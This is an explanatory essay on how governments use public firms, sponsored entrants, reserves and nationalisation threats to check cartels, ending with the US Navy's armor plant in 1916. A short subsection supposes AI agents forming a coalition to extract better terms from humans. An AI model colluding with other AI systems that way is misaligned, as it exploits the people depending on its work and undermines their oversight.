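# Public enterprises, sponsored entrants and strategic reserves as checks on collusion, and whether independent AI systems could play the same part

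## Why governments have put their own rivals into markets

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to restrict output or raise prices. Members may also divide up territory or customers, or decide who will win an auction. Most countries now outlaw cartels, and governments usually try to break them by prosecuting their members. Sometimes they regulate the price instead. A third, less common approach is to bring in a seller that does not share the members' interest in a high price. Governments have done this by building their own factories, backing private or non-profit newcomers, and selling from stockpiles.

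Cartels overcharge buyers by a median of about 25 percent, according to a broad survey of price studies cited in Levenstein and Suslow's encyclopedia entry *Cartels*. The average cartel lasts between five and seven years, but many collapse within a year and a sizeable share last more than a decade.

### How sellers hold a price up

Every member of a cartel has a reason to cheat. If the others keep their prices high, a seller that quietly cuts its own can take their customers. Members hold back because they expect the others to retaliate.

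Suppose two firms sell an identical product and each earns a profit of 50 a year as long as both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other slightly, it takes nearly the whole 100. The other responds with a price war, and from then on neither makes a profit. Undercutting therefore earns a firm about 100 once, while keeping to the high price earns it 50 every year. The high price is the better choice if the firm values profit next year at least half as much as the same profit this year. With three firms, each share falls to 33, so undercutting is more tempting and the threshold rises from one half to two thirds. Economists call this threshold the critical discount factor, meaning the least weight sellers must place on future profit for collusion to last. The example follows *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission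 that uses the critical discount factor to judge how easily firms in different kinds of industry can collude.

The two firms can make this calculation without meeting or speaking. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects retaliation if it undercuts the others. The result can look much like the conduct of a single dominant firm, but the law treats it very differently. CentroCompetencia, a Chilean centre for competition law, notes that competition law does not count such parallel conduct as illegal, a position that in Europe goes back at least to a 1972 case about dyestuffs. A prosecutor who cannot show an agreement has little basis for a case, and that alone gives governments a reason to look for other tools.

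### Why newcomers do not always end it

If a product costs 60 to make and sells for 100, outsiders will want to make it. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) lists such entry as one of three problems that a cartel faces from its first day, along with coordinating its members and stopping them from cheating. The danger of entry grows over time because outsiders need time to respond. In the paper's 19 case studies, entry was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the episodes, while cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In other samples, entry caused a smaller share of breakdowns, between 13 and 26 percent. These figures are rough because none of the samples is random, and in some of them prosecutors in effect chose the cases.

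Ordinary entry can weaken both cartels and tacit collusion. Chinese supply of vitamin B1 grew so fast that the cartel's share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 percent in its first three years, according to European Commission decisions cited in Bos and Harrington's *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (2010). *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion*, by Bourreau, Sun and Verboven, studies a low-cost operator's entry into the French mobile market. The three incumbents had until then held back from offering cheap brands that would take sales from their existing ones. All three launched such brands after the entry, and in the paper's model only a breakdown of tacit collusion could explain the launches.

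Waiting for a private competitor to enter a cartel's market may take a long time. Cartels tend to form in industries that need a lot of capital, where entry is already slow, and successful cartels then add barriers of their own. Levenstein and Suslow describe research on British merchant shipping cartels, which met some entrants with price wars. A typical war lasted about three months and cut prices by half on the routes the entrant had chosen. Financially weak entrants were the most likely targets. Other cartels got help from the state. Salt producers sought regulations that would keep outsiders away, potash producers sought an export tariff, and citric acid producers sought protection against cheap imports. A government trying to bring in a rival may therefore find that one of its earlier policies helped to keep rivals out.

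The other answer applies even when entry succeeds. A newcomer that wants profit has no particular reason to want a low price. In Bos and Harrington's model, each firm can produce only up to a fixed capacity. A small firm that joined the cartel would have to cut its sales and would barely raise the price. It does better to stay outside, charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything it can make, which economists call sheltering under the cartel's umbrella. The cartel loses some customers, but buyers as a whole still pay close to the cartel price.

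Cartels commonly operate alongside sellers that haven't joined them. Bos and Harrington cite a study of 54 well-known international cartels, 53 of which had such outsiders, so an outsider's presence is poor evidence that a cartel is in trouble.

How much outsiders can raise their prices under a cartel's umbrella depends mostly on how cheaply they can expand. In *Umbrella Effects*, Inderst, Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe analyse small outsiders that take the market price as given. If each extra unit costs these firms more than the last, they expand a little, their price rises, and the cartel survives with fewer sales. If they can make any quantity at the same unit cost, they expand until the price falls back to that cost, and the cartel gains nothing. Spare capacity therefore matters much more than the number of outsiders.

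Newcomers may also join the cartel. Several of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies invited entrants to join, sometimes without disturbing the price. Or a newcomer may sell itself to an incumbent. Mason and Weeds (2007), in *Merger Policy, Entry, and Entrepreneurship*, point out that such a merger reduces competition later, but that the chance to sell out if things go badly helps persuade an entrant to take the risk.

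### What a government can put into the market

A government that has lost patience with private entry has three main instruments.

The first is the public firm, which a government owns and directs to pursue something other than profit alone, such as selling at cost or keeping a region supplied. A market with few sellers, at least one of them a public firm, is called a mixed oligopoly. Poyago-Theotoky, in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, traces the modern theory to a 1966 article that presented such a market as a middle way between complete state ownership and private ownership under regulation and antitrust law. In these models, a public firm's effect on prices depends heavily on its costs and its exact orders. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* argues that a public firm may have stronger reasons than a private one to sell below cost, raise its rivals'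 costs or keep new firms out, because it cares less about the lost profit. A government that used a public firm to break up a cartel could therefore end up deterring other firms from entering the market.

A sponsored entrant is a private or non-profit rival that a government creates, finances or protects so that it will compete. The case for one is strongest where the cost of getting started is the main obstacle. *Competition and subsidies in the deregulated US local telephone industry* (2015) describes a situation in which a government lifts the controls on a monopoly, but entry costs keep rivals out and the monopolist is free to charge what it likes. Subsidising new firms' entry is one remedy. The OECD's *Pro-Competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) also includes government purchasing among the ways to bring in new competitors, and a large government order can be worth as much to a new firm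 as a grant. But a sponsored entrant that seeks profit has the same incentives as any other firm. Once it has spent the subsidy, it may match its rivals' high prices or look for a buyer. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the government asks for in return, and on whether it can still enforce those terms ten years later.

A strategic reserve is a government-held stock of a commodity that officials can sell when supply is short or prices are high. It is the quickest of the three checks because the goods already exist, but it is also the only one that runs out. Colluding producers can cut their output to offset a sale or wait for it to end, and a government that wants to refill the reserve has to buy in the same market. Reserves suit metals and oil, which can be stored, but are no use for electricity or telephone calls.

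All three overlap with what American writers call a public option, a government service that exists alongside private ones, but public options have a different aim. Kahn (2026), in *The Public Options Tool Kit*, judges them by access, public value and accountability, and a programme could do well on all of these without weakening a cartel. Kahn also observes that in American higher education, public money that helped students to pay, with no policy to expand good supply, led existing colleges to raise their prices. Such subsidies help buyers to afford a high price but don't give them another supplier.

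### How a rival can bring prices down

The simplest way for a government's rival to check collusion is to add supply. This lowers the price if the rival is large enough, or can grow fast enough, to replace what the colluding sellers hold back. A private outsider at full capacity may be content to sell at the high price, whereas a government can tell its own firm to charge less and build more capacity.

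A rival can also reveal costs. Buyers and regulators seldom know what a product costs to make, and sellers have good reason to keep the figure vague. A public operation that publishes its accounts can serve as a yardstick, meaning that its costs and prices show what private sellers could charge. (The word became famous in the 1930s, when Franklin Roosevelt applied it to public electric power.) The operation can be quite small, since it does not need to supply the whole market. But somebody must be able to act on the figure, such as a regulator who sets rates or a large buyer who can refuse to pay more. The comparison must also be fair, which is hard when the public operation borrows cheaply or pays no tax. Publishing too much can backfire. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that collusion is easier when sellers can see one another's prices and sales, because cheating then shows up quickly. A government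 adds little to this risk by publishing its own plant's costs, but publishing every private seller's prices might help a cartel monitor its members.

Finally, the possibility of public entry may change how private firms behave, even if entry never happens. This is called the threat effect. Ivaldi and colleagues illustrate it with the same two firms as before. Suppose that each year a newcomer has a chance *μ* of arriving and selling at cost for that year. A firm gains as much as before from cheating today, but it gives up less expected future profit, because entry would have removed some of that profit anyway. The critical discount factor therefore rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *μ*). If *μ* is 1/2, the critical discount factor is 2/3, the same as if a third colluding firm had joined the market permanently.

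That result assumes a newcomer that sells at cost and leaves before the others can draw it into their scheme. A private firm with a new plant to pay for does not fit that description well. A public firm ordered to sell at cost fits at least the first half, which is perhaps the best theoretical reason to think a threat of public entry could do more than a threat of private entry.

In practice, a government that threatens to build usually says it will do so only if prices stay high. Sellers then have a reason to lower the price together, just far enough to make the plan look unnecessary. Buyers gain, but the collusion may survive at the lower price, and sellers can restore the old price once the government drops the plan.

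### One seller or several

Some of the most famous public rivals faced a monopolist rather than a cartel, such as an electric company with a territory to itself. This limits what those cases can prove about checking collusion.

A public rival can put pressure on a monopolist by taking its customers, exposing its costs or threatening to expand. It can do the same to colluding sellers, but it may also upset the understanding among them. Each colluding seller holds back only because of what it expects the others to do, so even a modest newcomer may disrupt the collusion if it makes future profits look less certain. A case in which a public plant forced a monopolist to cut its rates is therefore good evidence that a rival can lower prices by providing a cost yardstick and taking customers, but weak evidence about whether it can set colluding sellers against each other.

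Adding one firm to a monopoly creates a market of two, the easiest number for tacit collusion. If the new firm seeks profit as much as the old monopolist does, the government may have paid to create a partner for the monopolist to collude with.

In industries with very large fixed costs, such as piped water, one firm may cover its costs while two firms splitting the same customers would both lose money. Economists call this a natural monopoly, which Poyago-Theotoky distinguishes from mixed oligopoly. The usual remedies are to regulate the single firm's price or to bring the whole operation into public ownership.

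### The same question about AI agents

An AI coalition is a group of AI agents that act together to get better terms from humans or to exclude others. If people depended on such agents for work they could not easily do or check themselves, they would be in much the same position as buyers facing a cartel. An independent AI system that could do or check the same work, and that humans kept outside the coalition, would then play the part of the public rival. Researchers disagree about whether such a system would stay independent, for reasons similar to the old worry that a new entrant would rather match a cartel's high price than undercut it.

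## What economic models predict when one seller does not seek profit

Suppose that a product's price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity on sale, and that each unit costs 20 to make. A cartel that controls the whole market earns 80 − *Q* on each unit, so its total profit is (80 − *Q*) × *Q*. Profit is zero when *Q* is 0 or 80, and highest halfway between, when *Q* is 40. The price is then 60, and the cartel earns 40 on each of 40 units, or 1,600.

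Now suppose a government opens a plant that supplies 20 units whatever the price. If the cartel sells *q* units, the price is 80 − *q* and the cartel's profit is (60 − *q*) × *q*. Its profit is highest when it sells 30 units, so the price falls to 50 and the profit to 30 × 30, or 900.

Buyers don't get the full benefit of the 20 extra units, because the cartel cuts its own output by 10. It offsets half of any fixed public supply in this way, so each public unit lowers the price by only half of one. To bring the price down to 40, the government would have to supply 40 units, as many as the cartel sold in the first place. (Sales from a stockpile would have the same effect for as long as the stock lasted.)

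### Why the cartel is no easier to break

The plant also makes collusion harder to sustain if it raises the critical discount factor. Suppose the cartel consists of two equal firms. Each decides how much to produce, and the price then adjusts until buyers take everything (Cournot competition). Let *C* be a firm's yearly profit from colluding, *D* its profit in a year when it cheats, and *N* its yearly profit when both firms compete. If one act of cheating ends the collusion for good, a firm that cheats gains *D* − *C* once and loses *C* − *N* in every later year. *Welfare-Improving Mixed Collusion* (Mota, Correia-da-Silva and Pinho, 2020) gives the critical discount factor as (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

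Without the public plant, each colluding firm makes 20 units and earns 800. If one firm cheats while the other still makes 20, the cheating firm does best by making 30 units, which lowers the price to 50 and earns it 900. If both compete, each makes about 26.7 units and earns about 711. The critical discount factor is therefore (900 − 800)/(900 − 711.1), or 9/17. The same steps with the public plant in place give the right-hand column.

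| | No public seller | Public seller supplies 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the firms collude | 60 | 50 |
| Price when they compete | 46.7 | 40 |
| Each firm's profit from colluding | 800 | 450 |
| Profit from cheating for a year | 900 | 506.25 |
| Each firm's profit from competing | 711.1 | 400 |
| Critical discount factor | 9/17 | 9/17 |

Every profit in the right-hand column is 9/16 of the one beside it, so the ratio stays the same. The public plant reduces the gain from cheating and the loss from the price war that follows by the same proportion.

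Fixed public supply could still end the collusion by making it less profitable. Each firm's yearly gain from colluding rather than competing falls from about 89 to 50. If the risk of fines and the trouble of staying coordinated cost a firm 60 a year, colluding is worthwhile before the plant opens but not afterwards. A cartel that runs no such risks, however, can continue at the lower price indefinitely.

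### A public firm that adjusts its output

A real public firm would probably not produce the same amount every year regardless of what its rivals did. Since Merrill and Schneider's 1966 article, economists have usually assumed a goal for the public firm and worked out its output from that goal. In the standard version, which Poyago-Theotoky sets out, the firm maximises total surplus, which is the gains of buyers plus the profits of all firms. It therefore raises output until the price equals its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

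If marginal cost is always 20, as in the example so far, the public firm makes up for any output its rivals withhold until the price is 20. The private firms earn nothing and stop producing, so there is no collusion to study. Most later work follows a 1989 paper by De Fraja and Delbono and assumes that marginal cost rises with output. Supplying everybody is then too expensive for the public firm, so private firms keep a share of the market.

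Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2018), in *Collusion in mixed oligopolies and the coordinated effects of privatization*, make the same assumption. They find that such a public firm makes collusion among its private rivals harder to sustain and possibly unprofitable.

A small example shows how that can happen. Demand is still 100 − *Q*, but a firm's first unit now costs about 1, its tenth about 10 and its fiftieth about 50, so *q* units cost *q*²/2 in total. One public firm faces two private ones. If the private firms compete, the public firm makes 33.3 units, each private firm makes 16.7, and the price is 33.3. Each private firm earns about 417.

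The two private firms now agree to restrict output. If the public firm stayed at 33.3 units, they would each cut back to 13.3, the price would rise to 40, and each would earn 444. But at a price of 40 the public firm can add to total surplus by making more, so it does. When all three have adjusted, the price is 37.5 and each private firm earns about 391, less than the 417 it earned by competing. Two equal private firms can't earn more than 417 each once the public firm has responded, so no other joint output would help them.

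This protection is incomplete. With three private firms in the example, colluders who take the public firm's response into account can gain about 2 percent. Correia-da-Silva and Pinho find that adding private firms can make collusion either easier or harder to sustain.

Their model also weakens the case for privatisation. De Fraja and Delbono had shown that selling the public firm raises total surplus if there are enough private firms, because the public firm makes too much of the output itself. In the example with three private firms, the public firm's last unit costs 28.6 to make, while a private rival could have made one more for about 14.3. If the government sells the public firm and all four firms then compete, total surplus rises from 3,878 to 3,889. If the four collude instead, it drops to 3,210, and the price nearly doubles from 28.6 to 55.6. Correia-da-Silva and Pinho conclude that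 privatisation does harm whenever the firms can collude afterwards, which they always can if they are patient enough.

If the government pays every firm the optimal subsidy per unit, standard theory implies that ownership makes no difference to output, profits or welfare. Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita (2018), in *A note on the privatization neutrality result with colluding private firms*, find that this no longer holds if the private firms cooperate to any degree, and that their cooperation weakens the government's reasons to privatise.

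### Announcing a rule in advance

The public firm can do even better if it commits in advance to how it will respond to private firms. De Donder's (2005) survey of the field, *L'entreprise publique en concurrence*, describes a rule under which the public firm calculates the total output that is best for society and promises to supply whatever the private firms do not.

In the example with two private firms, the best total output is 75 units, which sell at 25 each. The public firm promises to make 75 units minus whatever the private firms make, so the price is 25 no matter what they do. Each private firm expands until its last unit costs 25 to make, and the public firm makes the remaining 25 units. If the private firms formed a cartel, they would choose the same output, because holding back supply would no longer raise the price.

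De Donder is cautious about this. The public firm has to know the demand and its rivals' costs, and it must be able to commit itself in a way that they cannot. The rivals must also believe that it would keep its promise even at a heavy loss. If both private firms shut down to test the promise, the public firm would have to make all 75 units, the last of them at a cost of 75, and sell them at 25. It would lose about 940. The private firms know that a finance ministry might not accept such losses for long.

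Most of these models also hold the number of firms fixed. *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry*, published in 2012, lets private firms enter and leave, and assumes a public firm that produces as much as it can without making a loss. Total output, total costs and welfare are then the same with or without the public firm, as long as both public and private firms can survive. When the public firm produces more, private firms leave until those that remain can cover their costs again. A public rival therefore seems most useful where something keeps private entrants out, which is also where cartels tend to last.

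### When a public firm helps the colluders

Colombo (2016), in *Mixed oligopolies and collusion*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion to Correia-da-Silva and Pinho. In Colombo's model, some private firms collude while a firm partly owned by the government stays outside the cartel. Raising the government's share in that firm may help the colluders.

In *Essays on Collusion*, Mota (2020) attributes this to how firms compete after one of them cheats. A more public firm tends to produce more once competition resumes, which lowers the private firms' profits. The private firms therefore have more to lose if collusion breaks down, so they are more careful to preserve it.

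Using the figures in the table above, suppose the public seller supplies 20 units while the private firms collude, but raises its supply to 28 if they start competing. Each private firm then earns 300 from competing instead of 400. Its profits from colluding and from cheating don't change, so the critical discount factor falls from 0.53 to 0.27. This makes collusion much easier to sustain, even though the public seller never supplies less than before.

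The effect reverses if the public seller supplies more while the private firms collude than while they compete. If it supplies 20 units during competition and 22 during collusion, the critical discount factor rises to 0.72, which makes collusion harder to sustain. If it supplies 28 units during collusion, each colluding firm earns only 338, less than the 400 it could earn by competing, so the firms have no reason to collude.

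A public firm may produce more than a private one at all times, so both effects can be present at once. The outcome depends on whether the extra output hurts the private firms more during collusion or during punishment. The surplus-maximising firm in the earlier example produces more when its rivals hold back, so it mainly reduces the reward for colluding. According to Mota, the extra output in Colombo's model matters mainly as part of the punishment. Colombo also varies the government's share in a firm that never joins the collusion, whereas Correia-da-Silva and Pinho study firms that are wholly public or wholly private, so the two results don't contradict each other.

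This makes "produce more" too simple an instruction for a government to give a public rival. The public firm should expand when private sellers cut back, and be slow to expand when they start a price war. Holding back may be hard to defend in public, because a firm that does so looks least useful to buyers during a price war.

The results also depend on whether firms set prices or quantities. Escrihuela-Villar and Guillén (2024), in *On Cournot and Bertrand competition in collusive mixed Oligopolies*, find that private firms that set prices want to collude as fully as they can when they compete with a public firm, a result that does not carry over to firms that set quantities. All these results assume that the public firm stays out of the collusion, although others, including Haraguchi and Matsumura (2017) in *Government-Leading Welfare-Improving Collusion*, have modelled public firms that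 take part.

### Threatening to nationalise one firm

A government may be able to deter collusion by threatening to take over a firm, without having to run one. Delbono and Lambertini (2014), in *Nationalization as credible threat against tacit collusion*, start with *n* identical private firms whose products are partial substitutes. A number *s* measures how close the substitutes are, from 0, where each firm has a separate market, to 1, where the products are identical. The government announces that it will nationalise one firm and tell it to maximise the sum of buyers' gains, its own profit, and the other firms' profits multiplied by a weight *b*.

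In a two-firm example, each firm's price is 100 minus its own output minus half of its rival's output. Neither firm has production costs, and *b* equals 1.

| | Profit of a private firm | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms private, colluding | 1,667 | 5,000 |
| Both firms private, competing | 1,600 | 5,600 |
| One firm nationalised | 816 | 6,122 |

A private firm earns about half as much beside a nationalised rival as it does in ordinary competition. If both firms believe that the government will nationalise one of them if they collude and leave them alone if they compete, they will compete, giving up 67 a year to avoid losing much more. In the journal version, *Nationalization as Credible Threat Against Collusion* (2016), Delbono and Lambertini say this removes the prisoners' dilemma that private firms usually face.

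Nationalising one of *n* firms leaves *n* − 1 others that could still collude. The government can make that unprofitable through its choice of *b*. A public firm that gives more weight to private profits cuts its output more when its rivals expand, and raises it more when they cut back. But there is a limit to how many firms the market can have if this is to work with every firm still producing. The limit is about six when the products barely compete, and eleven when *s* is one half. There is no limit when the products are nearly identical. Delbono and Lambertini suspect that above the limit the government would have to threaten more than one firm.

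They argue that the threat is credible because carrying it out would raise welfare. The government can show it is serious by setting money aside for the purchase. It would pay at most the firm's cartel profit and would get back whatever the firm earned under public ownership, so it needs to reserve only the difference, which it never spends if the threat works.

### Can the government promise to leave competing firms alone?

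To deter collusion, the government has to convince firms that it will nationalise one of them if they collude, but not if they compete. The second part is hard to believe, because Delbono and Lambertini prove that nationalising a firm raises welfare even when the firms are competing. In their two-firm example, the government would gain 1,122 by nationalising a firm if the two collude, and 522 if they compete.

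The firms can work this out too. If they expect a government that cares about welfare to nationalise one of them even if they compete, the threat of nationalisation gives them no reason to compete. They may as well earn 1,667 a year rather than 1,600 until it happens.

Something outside the model has to make the government hold back, and the simplest candidate is a cost of nationalisation. Delbono and Lambertini leave out the purchase price because it only moves money from the government to the firm's owners, which doesn't change total surplus. But a takeover may also disrupt the firm's work, require unpopular taxes or lead to worse management. In the example, the threat works only if such costs fall between 522 and 1,122 a year, which nothing guarantees. At 800, nationalising would be worthwhile if firms colluded but wasteful if they competed, so the promise would be believable. At 300 the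 government would want to nationalise in either case, and at 1,500 in neither.

Economists do not agree on how large these costs are. De Donder points out that in such models the best policy is usually to nationalise the entire industry, unless public firms are inherently less efficient, and he thinks this suggests a problem with the models. Studies comparing the costs of public and private firms have given mixed results.

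A law could also restrict the government, for example by allowing nationalisation only after a court had found collusion. That would make the promise much more believable, but if the collusion were tacit, the court would have no agreement to find. In the model, the government knows demand and every firm's costs, so it can recognise collusion from outputs alone. Delbono and Lambertini leave the case of a less informed government to later work. Such a government might mistake high costs for collusion, and firms that feared this would have less reason to compete.

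If the purchase price covers the full value of the cartel profit, an owner loses nothing when the government takes over the firm. The losses fall on the firms that remain private, so some owners might welcome a takeover.

### Setting each firm's price by the costs of others

Some governments regulate private firms that each serve their own territory, such as local water companies, but the regulator does not know how low the firms' costs could be. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed setting each firm's price by the costs of comparable firms. This form of yardstick competition needs no public firm and no rivalry for customers.

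Suppose three water companies each sell 100 units at a cost of 20 per unit. A company could reduce its unit cost to 15 by spending 300 a year on better management. If the regulator sets each company's price equal to that company's unit cost, no company has a reason to spend the money, because its price would fall along with its costs.

Under Shleifer's scheme, each company's price is the average unit cost of the other two. A company that cuts its cost to 15 while the others stay at 20 can still charge 20. It saves 500 and spends 300, so it gains 200. The other two have the same incentive, and once all three have cut their costs, each charges 15. The regulator also pays each company the average that the other two spend on cutting costs, here 300, so that they all break even. The total bill for each territory falls from 2,000 to 1,800.

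The scheme fails if the companies collude. Suppose the regulator relies on their reports, and all three cut their costs to 15 but conceal the spending and keep reporting a cost of 20. Each then collects 500 more than its running costs and makes a profit of 200 a year after paying for the improvements.

This collusion is unusually stable. A member of an ordinary cartel can gain by undercutting the others, but here a company's report affects only the other companies' prices, so an honest report would cost them money and gain the company nothing. Audits would help, because the companies could then keep their prices up only by actually running at high cost. That might suit managers who want an easy life, but a company that became efficient while the others did not would gain 200 in the first year.

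Later economists, including Thomas Tangerås in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (2002), have looked for versions that work even if the firms coordinate. They generally assume that the firms will agree on what to report, and choose payments so that the firms cannot gain as a group by lying. In the water example, the three companies make nothing if they are honest and 600 between them if they lie. The regulator can narrow that gap by letting companies that report low costs keep part of the saving, or by offering worse terms to those that report high costs. The first option leaves customers with less of the benefit, and the second hurts companies that truthfully report high costs.

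How much the regulator can still learn depends on how similar the companies are. Shleifer's scheme works best when their costs rise and fall together, because each company's costs are then a good guide to the others'. But if the companies always have the same costs and always agree on their reports, the regulator learns no more from comparing them than from looking at one.

A comparator with no interest in high prices would partly solve this problem. Suppose one of the three water companies is public and honestly reports a cost of 15 and spending of 300. Under the averaging formula, the other two can charge only 17.50, and the profit from their false reports falls from 200 to 100 each. If the regulator used only the public company's figures, that profit would disappear. The result would then depend on whether the public company was as efficient as it could be and whether its costs were a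 fair guide to those of the other two.

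## The United States Navy's armor plant, 1916 to 1945

In August 1916 Congress voted to build a factory to make steel armor for battleships. Three steel companies, Carnegie, Bethlehem and Midvale, already supplied the Navy and could together make more armor than it needed. But many in Congress believed the companies had stopped competing, and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted a government plant to bring the price down.

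### How the Navy came to rely on three firms

The Navy had created the armor industry. In the 1880s it began to build steel warships and wanted the armor made in the United States, so that a war could not cut off the supply. Bethlehem signed the first contract in June 1887, agreeing to supply about 6,700 tons at an average of $536 a ton, according to the industry's own account, the American Iron and Steel Association's *History of the Manufacture of Armor Plate for the United States Navy* (1899). By 1890 the Navy needed a second supplier, but Carnegie turned the work down as unprofitable and accepted only after the President and the Navy Secretary urged it to reconsider. It received the same prices as Bethlehem, so the two did not compete on price even at the start.

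The Navy had little idea what armor ought to cost. In 1896 Congress told Navy Secretary Hilary Herbert to find out. Both armor makers refused to give him their cost figures. They did not want rivals to see them, and they did not want to admit that a customer could use them to dispute the price. Naval officers put labor and materials at $196 a ton. Herbert added $50 for upkeep of the plant, a 50 percent profit and $20 for nickel, and arrived at roughly $400 a ton.

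The American Iron and Steel Association objected that Herbert had assumed a $1.5 million plant making 3,000 tons a year. It said the real plants had cost at least twice as much and made about 2,000 tons. By its figures, upkeep alone came to $150 a ton, and a price of $400 left a profit of only $34. Twenty years later the two sides were still arguing about how to count the cost of a plant that stood idle much of the time.

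In 1897 Congress capped the price at $300 a ton, and neither firm would bid. That July it directed the Navy to take steps toward a government armor factory if nobody would sell within the limit. A board of naval officers spent four months on a report, but Congress did not build the factory. It raised the limit to $400 in May 1898, and the Navy signed contracts at that price in June. In *The Armor Question*, Herbert's successor, Long, told the Senate that armor for the previous two battleships had cost about $578 a ton, including nickel.

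The price had fallen by about 30 percent, though it is hard to separate the effect of the cap from that of the threat to build a factory. The firms could still refuse to sell until they were offered more. In 1899 the Navy advertised in ten cities for about 24,000 tons of an improved armor, with legal limits of $400 a ton for some ships and $300 for others. The only bid came from a scrap dealer with no armor plant.

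### Why the bids matched

Midvale had entered the market by 1906, and at first it competed hard. That July it bid $346 a ton, which was $70 to $95 less than Carnegie and Bethlehem, according to the trade paper Marine Review's *Armor Plate Contract* (1906). The Navy gave Midvale half the order and let the other two firms take a quarter each at Midvale's price. The Navy Secretary explained that they would otherwise have to close their armor plants and dismiss their workers, which would leave the Navy dependent on a single maker. At the time, the law forbade the Navy to buy armor abroad or make its own.

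Splitting the order kept three plants open, but it removed most of the reward for bidding low, because Midvale's rivals could match its price afterwards and still get half the work.

A year later Midvale bid $410. Carnegie and Bethlehem both bid $420 for the main class of armor, and Marine Review's *Battleship and Armor Bids* (1907) found that their offers were identical, including the date deliveries would begin.

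Daniels took office in 1913 and soon met the same pattern. Newspapers reported it that August under headlines such as the Salt Lake Herald-Republican's *Armor Bids Identical; Explanation is Sought!* (1913). *To Break the Armour Ring* (1914), in New Zealand's Evening Post, summarised his annual report. Daniels complained that the three bids seldom differed by more than a few dollars and were often "identical to a cent". He also showed that American firms had supplied Italy in 1911 at £79 a ton (about $385) while charging their own Navy £84. They were selling armor for a Japanese battle cruiser at about £81, while similar material for an American battleship cost from £88 to over £100.

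All this is consistent with a secret agreement, but three firms could also have learned to bid alike without one. American Heritage's *The Armor-plate Scandal* (2025), an essay hostile to the government plant, blames the Navy's practice of sharing out orders, which left companies no reason to bid low. That practice explains the prices better than the matching delivery dates of 1907. Midvale had offered a different date, so the Navy had evidently not fixed one. The Senate's naval committee reported in February 1916 that it had found "every evidence of combination and collusion instead of competition, but no proof".

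### Bethlehem's campaign

*Origins*, a local history of the plant, says Daniels became convinced that only the threat of a government plant would force the steelmakers to bid reasonably. Naval officers had estimated that such a plant could make armor for $314 a ton, while the Navy was paying $454. By early 1916 the Senate was considering a bill to spend $11 million on a plant that could make 20,000 tons a year.

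Bethlehem Steel answered with a series of bulletins to Congress and advertisements in 3,257 newspapers. In July 1916 it reprinted them in a pamphlet, along with favourable editorials from around the country.

Its argument about capacity was hard to answer. The Navy expected to need 24,000 tons a year for the next five years, and the three private plants could already make 32,000. Since the Navy usually filled its own factories before ordering from anyone else, a government plant would leave the private firms 4,000 tons. In an average year, when the Navy needed about 10,000 tons, they would get nothing. Bethlehem had put more than $7 million into equipment that could make only armor, and it had entered the business at the Navy's request. If the private plants closed, the country would also be without their spare capacity in a war.

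A smaller government plant would have left more work for the private armor makers, but its armor would have cost more. In 1913 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had estimated that armor would cost $279 a ton from a 20,000-ton plant running at full capacity and $354 a ton from a 5,000-ton plant.

Bethlehem also denied that its price was high. The Navy was paying $425 a ton by 1916, compared with $460 in France, $490 in Germany and $503 in Britain. Japan, the only country with a government plant, paid $490. Daniels accepted that Britain paid more. But foreign prices were a poor guide to what competing firms would charge, because the foreign navies may have been overpaying too. Long had reported in 1899 that a single company held the rights to the best process, that makers in all those countries were using or adopting it, and that the company charged a royalty averaging $50 a ton.

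Bethlehem was less convincing about its sales abroad. It admitted that it had sold 1,339 tons to Russia in the mid-1890s for $249 a ton, but described these as small sample lots that had led to a later sale at $524. That tonnage equaled about 40 percent of what Bethlehem supplied to the American Navy in an average year. The company said that it had since sold only 25 tons abroad for less than it charged at home. Even if this was true, it did not answer Daniels, whose complaint about Italy and Japan concerned American firms as a group.

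Daniels estimated that the government could make armor for about $263 a ton. Bethlehem agreed that this was roughly the cost of the shop work in a plant running at full capacity. But the estimate left out administration, insurance, taxes, depreciation and interest, and no armor plant ran at full capacity. Bethlehem's own plant had averaged little more than a quarter of its capacity since 1887.

### What the price offer shows about the threat

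Bethlehem made larger concessions as the bill advanced. While the Senate was considering it, the company offered to cut the price of side armor from $425 to $395 for five years, or to let accountants examine its costs and then agree a price with the Navy Secretary. After the Senate passed the bill in March, Bethlehem said it would accept any price set by the Federal Trade Commission, the new competition agency. In June it offered to sell at its operating cost plus whatever the Commission allowed for overheads, interest and depreciation.

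Opponents called this a "death-bed repentance". The *Stockton Mail*, a California newspaper, argued in an editorial headlined "A threat is sufficient" that the government should use the threat to get a fair price and save the $11 million. Bethlehem reprinted the editorial too, with a note denying that it had ever overcharged.

The cut of $30 is weak evidence for a threat effect. Bethlehem expected the new naval programme to raise its output from about one third of capacity to two thirds, which would have lowered its costs anyway. In 1906 a board of naval officers estimated that armor cost 30 percent more to make at one third of capacity than at full capacity, but only 10 percent more at two thirds. If the full-capacity cost was $262, Bethlehem's shop cost would have fallen from about $341 to $288, and the company was offering the Navy little more than half of that saving.

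Nor was $395 as low as Bethlehem made out. The company told Congress that the government had not paid so little for more than ten years. But in July 1906, less than ten years earlier, Bethlehem had agreed to supply part of an order at Midvale's price of $346. The two prices may cover different mixes of plate, but one private firm's low bid seems to have moved the price further than the threat of an $11 million factory. (The threat may have done some of its work earlier, since the price had already slipped from $454 to $425 under Daniels.)

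The offer to let a federal agency set the price is much better evidence. In 1896 Bethlehem had refused to let its customer use cost figures to dispute the price, but now it was inviting the government to do so. It openly explained that any price above its running costs was better than losing the whole plant. Those costs were below $300 a ton, so the government could probably have pushed the price well under $395. That kind of pressure works best on a firm that has already built its plant. The next company the Navy asked to build a plant might have refused, or demanded a high price in advance to cover the risk.

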